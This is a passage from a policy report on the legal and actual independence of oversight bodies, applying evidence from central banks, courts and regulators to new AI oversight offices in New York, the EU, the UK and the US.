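Outside pressure can also produce a law that a country's own leaders don't want. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the IMF pressed Zimbabwe to reform its central bank in 1995, and they suspect that reforms imposed on reluctant leaders are the least likely to work. The two findings are compatible if outside pressure works only when the outside body keeps monitoring the government after the law passes, because a lender that checks only whether parliament has voted gives the government no reason to respect the law once the money arrives.

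### Which predictors could be causes

The table summarizes the evidence on each predictor. "Strength" is how reliably the predictor is associated with independence or with better results, whether or not it causes them.

| Predictor | Bodies tested | Direction | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong statute | Regulators, courts, central banks | More independence in practice, or better results | Moderate; depends on method |
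| Rule of law | Regulators in 17 countries | More independence | Fairly strong |
| Veto players | Regulators; courts worldwide | More independence; smaller gap | Fairly strong |
| Constraints on the executive | Central banks in 52 countries | Reform lowers inflation most at medium levels | Moderate against strong constraints, weak against weak ones |
| Press freedom | Courts worldwide | Smaller gap | Moderate |
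| Democracy | Courts worldwide; central banks in 155 countries | Smaller gap; reform works better | Moderate |
| Corruption | Courts worldwide | Larger gap | Moderate |
| Age | Regulators | More independence in one study, no clear effect in another | Weak |
| Reputation | American agencies; audit offices | More independence | Weak; mostly histories and interviews |
| Professional networks | European regulators | More independence | Weak; one small study |
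| Outside anchors | Central banks | More independent governors | Moderate while the pressure lasts |

The case for a causal effect is strongest for veto players. The mechanism is simple, the same pattern appears in both regulators and courts, and neither can do much to change how many parties govern the country. But another factor, such as a political culture that values compromise, could still explain both the number of governing parties and whether legal guarantees hold.

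The statute itself probably has some effect too. The evidence comes from two bodies of research that have different weaknesses, though neither is convincing alone. The research on regulators finds an effect on practice, but it can't rule out that governments that never intended to interfere wrote stronger laws. Only the central bank research uses an instrumental variable to address reverse causation, and it measures results rather than interference.

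The rule of law is the strongest predictor of whether legal guarantees hold, but also the hardest to interpret as a cause. A government that respects a regulator's statute is obeying the law, so the rule of law partly consists of the behaviour it is supposed to explain. It is useful for forecasting what will happen in a particular country, but much less useful to people drafting a guarantee.

Press freedom plausibly helps legal guarantees hold because publicity makes interference riskier for politicians, which fits the finding that a free press can make up for a weak electoral commission. Corruption and democracy are harder to separate from the independence of courts, and the studies of age and networks are too small to support a causal claim. Outside anchors, such as an application to join the EU, could well be causal, but governments that apply have usually decided to reform already, and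 researchers can't easily observe what they would have done without applying.

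## What the evidence implies for AI oversight bodies

Governments began setting up bodies to oversee artificial intelligence (AI) in 2023, and most of these bodies have little legal independence. Some test AI models for dangerous abilities, while others enforce laws on the companies that build them. The evidence on the gap comes from central banks, courts, regulators, electoral commissions and audit offices, so applying it to AI bodies requires inference. The inference is weakest where AI bodies depend on private companies in ways that courts and audit offices do not.

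### Where AI bodies sit in law

| Body | Where it sits | Who chooses and removes its head | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| National authorities under the EU's AI Act | Each country decides | National law decides | The member state |
| The European Commission's AI Office | Inside the Commission | The Commission | The EU budget |
| New York's AI oversight office | The state's Department of Financial Services | The department, whose own head serves at the governor's pleasure | Large AI developers |
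| UK AI Security Institute | The government's science and technology department | The department | The government |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | An agency of the Commerce Department | The administration | Congress |

The EU's AI Act leaves much of its enforcement to the member states. Under the European Commission's *Article 70*, each state must have at least one market surveillance authority, which checks whether companies comply, and at least one notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify AI products. These authorities must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and the state must give them enough money and skilled staff. The act's explanatory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 154*, adds that members of the authorities should avoid any action incompatible with their duties.

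Article 70 does not specify who appoints the head of an authority, for how long, or on what grounds a government may dismiss them. By contrast, the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives members of data protection authorities terms of at least four years and allows their dismissal only for serious misconduct or if they no longer qualify for the post. Clyde & Co's *Preparing for enforcement* (2025) describes how some countries are creating new AI authorities while others give the work to existing bodies such as data protection authorities. An AI authority's legal independence may therefore depend mostly on which body its government picks. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule in choosing one a week before the deadline of 2 August 2025.

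The European Commission itself supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, through its AI Office. It created the office by its own decision in January 2024, and the office's staff work for the Commission.

New York's office enforces the RAISE Act, a state law on the most capable ("frontier") models that takes effect in January 2027. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the office can also issue regulations and charge developers fees. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), section 1420 of the act, places the office within the Department of Financial Services and requires it to report to the department's superintendent. The New York State Senate's *Superintendent* (2014) states that the governor appoints the superintendent with the state senate's consent and that the superintendent serves "at the pleasure of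 the governor".

The British government set up its institute inside a ministry in 2023, without an act of parliament. The US centre also began without its own statute. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a US House committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill to establish the centre in law. A body without a statute can still do good work, but it has no legal guarantee against a minister who wants to redirect it.

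### Scoring two of them

The table assesses New York's office and a national authority under Article 70 on the same six provisions used earlier to compare an energy regulator with a medicines agency. For New York, it treats the superintendent as the head because the office reports to the superintendent. "Missing" means the provisions described above do not settle the question.

| Provision | Weight | New York's office | Article 70 authority |
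|---|---|---|---|
| Head holding other public offices | 1.52 | Missing | Missing |
| Statement of independence in the law | 1.09 | 0 | 1 |
| Reappointment of the head | 1.06 | 0 | Missing |
| Dismissal of the head | 0.58 | 0 | Missing |
| Control of the budget | 0.16 | Missing | Missing |
| Source of funding | 0.13 | 1 | Missing |
| **Score if missing answers earn 0** | | **0.03** | **0.24** |
| **Score if missing answers earn 1** | | **0.40** | **1.00** |

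New York gets 0 for reappointment because the superintendent can serve without limit, and 0 for dismissal because the governor needs no reason to dismiss the superintendent. It scores only on the fees. The lower score is 0.13 ÷ 4.54 = 0.03. The higher score adds full marks for outside offices and the budget, giving 1.81 ÷ 4.54 = 0.40. Other state laws, such as ethics rules for officials, may resolve some of the open questions, but they could not raise the score above 0.40.

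The Article 70 authority could score anything from 0.24 to 1. It is certain to get credit only for the statement of independence, and the rest depends on national law. Researchers disagree about how to score questions that a law leaves open, and most of the Article 70 score would depend on that choice, so it makes sense to score each country's own law instead.

Neither range measures actual independence. New York's governor may never interfere, much as Australian governments never used their power over the central bank. But New York's office has no convention like the one that protected Australia's central bank for decades.

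### Choosing the head

Governments placed allies more often in European regulators with strong formal independence, and politically motivated appointments became more common at central banks that controlled policy and had well-protected governors. Both findings have the weaknesses described earlier. If they are right, politicians take an interest in a post once its holder can make important decisions without a minister's approval.

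Most AI oversight bodies now have too little power for anyone to gain much by controlling who leads them. If a body could delay the release of a leading model, one decision might affect a company's value and the government's military plans. The government would probably be more tempted to appoint an ally to lead such a body than to lead an electricity regulator.

A government's allies are also harder to recognise in AI. Ennser-Jedenastik looked for party membership, candidacies and jobs with politicians. Someone who has spent their whole career at an AI company may have none of these and still be the government's choice because the company's owners are close to the president. Researchers would need to record company ties as well as party ties, and would often find both in the same person.

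The same difficulty applies to ordinary hiring, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the firms that make them. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that the office's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, was head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. Theta Lake does not build frontier models, and Gilman's background is relevant experience rather than evidence of capture, but it shows where a new office is likely to look for staff.

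### Dismissals and acting heads

New York's state senate has a say in appointing the superintendent but not in removing them. Melton and Ginsburg's work on courts suggests that this is a poor combination, since a neutral selection procedure achieves less when the executive can dismiss the person selected. The governor can also leave the post unfilled. During a vacancy, section 202 allows the governor to choose one of the superintendent's deputies to act until the post is filled, with no senate vote and no time limit in that section.

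The US centre's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. According to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), the administration hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The director of the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), then became acting head, and the centre still had no permanent head in November.

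If the first director lasted a week, the two directors' average tenure was about a month and a half, or a turnover rate of more than seven a year. Hanretty and Koop's regulators averaged 0.19 a year. Two departures are far too few for a reliable rate, and people leave new organisations for many reasons. The political vulnerability measure would err in the opposite direction. It would count neither departure, because the last change of government was more than a year earlier.

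Dismissal works the same way at an AI body as elsewhere, but the legal delay that follows could do more harm. Rebecca Slaughter waited 15 months between her dismissal from the Federal Trade Commission and the Supreme Court's final ruling. Large developers in New York must normally send the state a summary of certain risk assessments every three months, so an AI regulator who spent 15 months in court would miss five rounds of them. A regulator who won would also return to oversee a different generation of models.

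### Money and specialists

Congress gave the US centre up to $10 million for 2026. ABC News puts this at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which implies roughly $80 million for the UK institute. The June bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call reports that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment. He also withdrew a proposal to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

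These figures do not show that anyone underfunded the centre to punish it. Obernolte conceded that nobody yet knew how much it needed. That uncertainty makes punitive cuts hard to detect, because researchers usually look for them by comparing a budget with what the body needs or used to get. A central bank or audit office has decades of past budgets, but an AI body has only a few years of them, during which its work has changed completely. A hostile government can therefore describe almost any sum as adequate.

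An AI oversight body probably faces a worse staff shortage than an audit office, because it has to hire from the same small group of specialists as companies that can pay far more. Some of its tests also need expensive computing power. A modest budget cut could therefore stop the most demanding tests while leaving the organisation apparently intact, as in the earlier example of the audit office that lost its travel money.

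Fees on developers help protect an oversight office's budget, because a finance ministry short of money has less reason to cut an office that pays for itself. Section 1428 of New York's RAISE Act, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), requires large developers to share the full cost of administering the law. But the section lets the department set the charges and does not specify who decides how much the office may spend. The superintendent could presumably collect the money and still assign the office too few people.

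Because the fee is compulsory, a company has less leverage than a voluntary donor would. However, the penalty for failing to file a disclosure statement is small. A developer can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for any company the section covers, since it applies only to those with revenue above $500 million. Other penalties under the act may also apply.

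### Getting information from AI companies

Many national audit offices do not get all the records that the law entitles them to see. An AI oversight body faces a different kind of problem, and on balance a harder one. Private companies hold the records it needs. Auditors can learn from a contract what a ministry agreed to pay, but no document fully shows what an AI model can do. The body also needs access to the model, often in a version the public never sees, and testers who know how to draw out its abilities.

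In the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), section 1422 of the act, the legislature gave the office two main flows of information:

- Developers must report a "critical safety incident", such as losing control of a model in a way that causes death or injury, within 72 hours of establishing it or of having good reason to believe it.
- Large developers must send summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, every three months or on another schedule that they request and the office accepts.

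Both flows depend on the company's own judgment. If a developer decides that an event fell short of a critical incident, the office may not learn of it unless an employee or somebody else reports it through the public channel that the act requires. The company can also choose what to leave out when it summarizes an assessment. The auditors would be in a similar position if they had to rely on each ministry's account of its own bookkeeping.

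Section 1422 also exempts the reports from the state's freedom of information law. This is reasonable because details of a security flaw could help an attacker, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the office ignored a serious warning because the governor wanted it to or because it feared the company. The section partly compensates by sharing information within government. The office may pass reports to the attorney general, whom New Yorkers elect separately from the governor, and from 2028 it must send an annual report to the governor and the leaders of both parties in the legislature. The annual report contains only anonymised incident totals, so it would be of little help in tracing one suppressed case.

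The US centre's position has been weaker because it relied on companies' goodwill. ABC News reports that leading AI companies agreed voluntarily, under President Joe Biden, to share details of their models with it. Testers have a reason to avoid embarrassing a company that can stop cooperating. By analogy with Hanretty and Koop's definition, a tester who softens a report for fear of losing access is less independent of the company, even if nobody has made a threat.

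Dependence on companies could in theory protect an oversight body from politicians, since the industry it oversees may side with it against ministers. There is a hint of this in the United States, where OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. But that request does not show that OpenAI would defend the centre's independence. A company may prefer one familiar federal tester to several stricter state regulators, and it could withdraw its support after the first damaging report.

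Companies and politicians may also want the same thing. The White House has favoured light regulation, and critics quoted by ABC News worried that closer ties between the centre and the White House could lead officials to alter or tone down findings to suit the industry. For central banks, the main concern is usually independence from politicians, because governments want low interest rates and commercial banks often do not. An AI body that protects itself only against ministers could lose its independence to combined pressure from politicians and companies.

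### New bodies without a reputation

There is only weak evidence that older agencies are more independent, but audit offices and historians of American government both describe reputation as a defence. AI bodies have had little time to build one. The US centre has had three names: the AI Safety Institute under Biden, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Each change makes it harder for the public to know what the centre is and whether to defend it.

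It has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. In August, members of Congress began asking why. If a testing body publishes nothing, journalists and legislators cannot judge its work, so they have no reason to object if a minister replaces its staff.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, whom the commerce secretary had invited six months earlier to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people thought this could bring the centre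 more prominence and money.

These news reports rely largely on unnamed officials, and they show a change in who supervises the centre but not a change in any test result. They are still consistent with the pattern at older bodies, where a government gains influence through staff and reporting lines without amending a statute, although the centre had no statute.

European governments can give AI oversight to an established data protection authority, which already has staff, allies and a record of defying companies. But its privacy specialists may know little about testing a model, and the authority may treat AI as a secondary task. Being new is less of a problem for an AI oversight body in one respect, because people already worry about the technology. Few voters notice a decision on network tariffs, but a minister who suppressed a warning about a dangerous model would risk a scandal if the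 warning leaked.

### When AI does the officials' work

Legal guarantees work partly because governments need people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. An auditor can decline to sign the accounts, a lawyer can refuse to defend an unlawful dismissal, and an engineer can tell a journalist that a test result has disappeared. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could replace officials who can now check a government by refusing to cooperate.

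The argument implies that an oversight body's statute could lose force without any change in its wording. Suppose a regulator employs 200 inspectors and a new head orders them to ignore one company's violations. If 20 resign in protest, the head faces a public scandal and a backlog of work. If AI agents do the inspections and eight people supervise them, the head has to persuade or replace only those eight. A rule protecting the head from dismissal does not prevent this when the head gives the order.

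This also applies to courts, audit offices and electoral commissions, so it could widen the gap between formal and actual independence at bodies that don't oversee AI. An AI regulator has an additional problem because the models it uses for inspections may come from a company it inspects.

The risk depends on who controls the models and what the models will refuse to do. A government could let an inspector general or a court see the instructions officials give to an AI system, which would leave a clearer record than a conversation in a minister's office. AI could also help a small office read far more records than its staff could. But a leader who wants to hide an order will resist keeping the record, and an office that relies on AI to save money may lose the people who would have noticed something wrong.

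### What *Slaughter* leaves possible

After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably cannot protect the members of a powerful AI commission from being fired without cause. Under the Court's test, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. An AI commission would do this if it wrote binding safety rules, judged violations or sued developers. The exception for the Federal Reserve is based on the history of America's early national banks, and an AI commission has no comparable history.

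Congress could still make the commission harder for a president acting alone to use. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority for decisions, along with Senate confirmation and fixed rulemaking procedures.

Suppose the commission has five seats, of which the president's party may hold three, and needs four members present and four votes to act. The president's allies then need at least one vote from the other party. If the president dismisses both minority members, three remain and the commission cannot act. The rule would stop a president from using the commission to punish a disfavoured company, but it would let them shut the commission down by dismissing two people. If the regulator's job is to stop dangerous releases, a hostile government may want it shut down. The Senate could also cause a shutdown by refusing to confirm new members.

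Congress could partly avoid this by deciding what happens when the commission fails to act. If a model may go on sale unless the commission objects, paralysis favours the developer. If a model needs approval first, paralysis stops its release, so the president and the industry both have a reason to keep the commission working. Congress requires approval for medicines, but whether it should do so for AI models is a separate and much larger dispute.

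The other route is a body that works for Congress, which *Slaughter* still allows. The nearest model is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress and whose head serves a 15-year term. An AI equivalent could employ specialists, test models that companies submit voluntarily, investigate incidents and publish its findings, while leaving enforcement to an executive agency.

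It is less clear whether such a body could compel a company to hand over an unreleased model. Doing so looks like carrying out a mandate against a private party, though congressional committees can issue subpoenas. Without some power to compel, the body would have secure leaders but depend on companies for access. American legislators may therefore have to choose between a powerful body that the president controls and an independent one that companies can refuse.

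The director of a modest centre inside a department might be an "inferior officer", an official who works under a department head. Older decisions let Congress restrict the removal of some such officers, and the Congressional Research Service notes that *Slaughter* has put those decisions in doubt without overruling them. A statute protecting the director of the US centre from removal might survive, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

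*Slaughter* concerns the federal president, so New York could still give the head of its AI office a fixed term and for-cause protection, subject to its own constitution. The larger threat to a state body is that the federal government takes away its powers, because even a fully independent office is of little use with no law to enforce. Spangler reports that Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Obernolte is also working with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, on a draft that would override many of them.

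### The case for entrenching AI bodies

The strongest practical reason to entrench independence is that reformers can change the law far faster than they can strengthen the rule of law, even if a better statute brings only a modest gain. An entrenched law is also harder to undo than an ordinary AI law, which a government with a bare majority could rewrite in a week. If changing the law requires two-thirds of parliament, the government has to persuade some of its opponents, and the public has time to notice. Evidence that veto players and shared control over removal protect regulators and judges supports this reasoning, although it does not test entrenchment itself.

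New bodies may also need written protection more than old ones. Bulmer describes how countries in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean put independent commissions into their constitutions after decolonisation because they could not rely on tradition and convention to keep judges, civil servants and election officials neutral. AI oversight bodies lack such conventions even in countries where older institutions have them.

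Governments may face a time-inconsistency problem with AI similar to the one they face with inflation. A government can sincerely promise to block any model that fails a safety test. But if a domestic company builds a valuable model that narrowly fails while a foreign rival is about to release its own, the government has a reason to relax the test. Companies that expect this will spend less on passing it. An oversight body that the government cannot easily overrule would make the promise more credible. This argument is by analogy, and it assumes that the body can judge safety well. Inflation is easy to measure, while experts still disagree about how dangerous a given model is.

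### The case against relying on entrenchment

Protecting a post from interference makes it more valuable to whoever makes the first appointment. If one party creates an AI commission, appoints its members and entrenches their terms, the next government inherits officials it can neither instruct nor remove. In Thailand, whoever controlled the selection committee could control even a well-protected electoral commission. An AI company might gain similar control over an AI commission if the law requires members to be technical experts and most of the candidates have worked for that company.

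Entrenchment can also preserve mistakes, and AI laws are likely to contain many. Section 1420 of the RAISE Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If a new method produces equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, the definition will not cover them. The legislature seems to have expected such problems, because it told the office to recommend updates to the act in its annual reports. An ordinary majority can adopt those recommendations. If the definition were in the constitution, the flaw could remain for years after the office reported it.

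There is also a democratic objection. Bulmer warns that independent institutions can weaken the legitimate role of party politics when they move from guarding procedures to making policy. Whether a model's weights were stolen is a technical question, but how much risk a country should accept in return for faster medical research or a stronger army is political, and voters may reasonably want to remove the people who decide it badly.

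There is little direct evidence that entrenchment works. Neither the research on hard-to-amend constitutions nor the research on constitutional electoral commissions shows that governments break entrenched guarantees less often. The seesaw effect also suggests that a government that cannot abolish an AI commission would look for other ways to control it, such as through its budget, the appointment of new members, or instructions to the ministries and companies that hold the information.

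Drafters can reduce the conflict between the two cases by separating the rules that protect an AI body from the rules it enforces. A constitution or a law that needs a special majority could cover how several institutions share the power to appoint members, who must agree to a dismissal, how the budget reaches the legislature, and the body's right to publish. Technical definitions and most regulatory powers could stay in ordinary law. This division is an inference from the evidence on older bodies, and no AI body described here has tried it.

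Term length is one of the difficult choices that remain. If a five-member commission has five-year terms and one vacancy a year, a government that lasts four years can fill four of the five seats. With ten-year terms and a vacancy every two years, it can fill only two. But a member appointed for ten years in 2016 would have started work before anyone had built the kind of language model these laws now cover.
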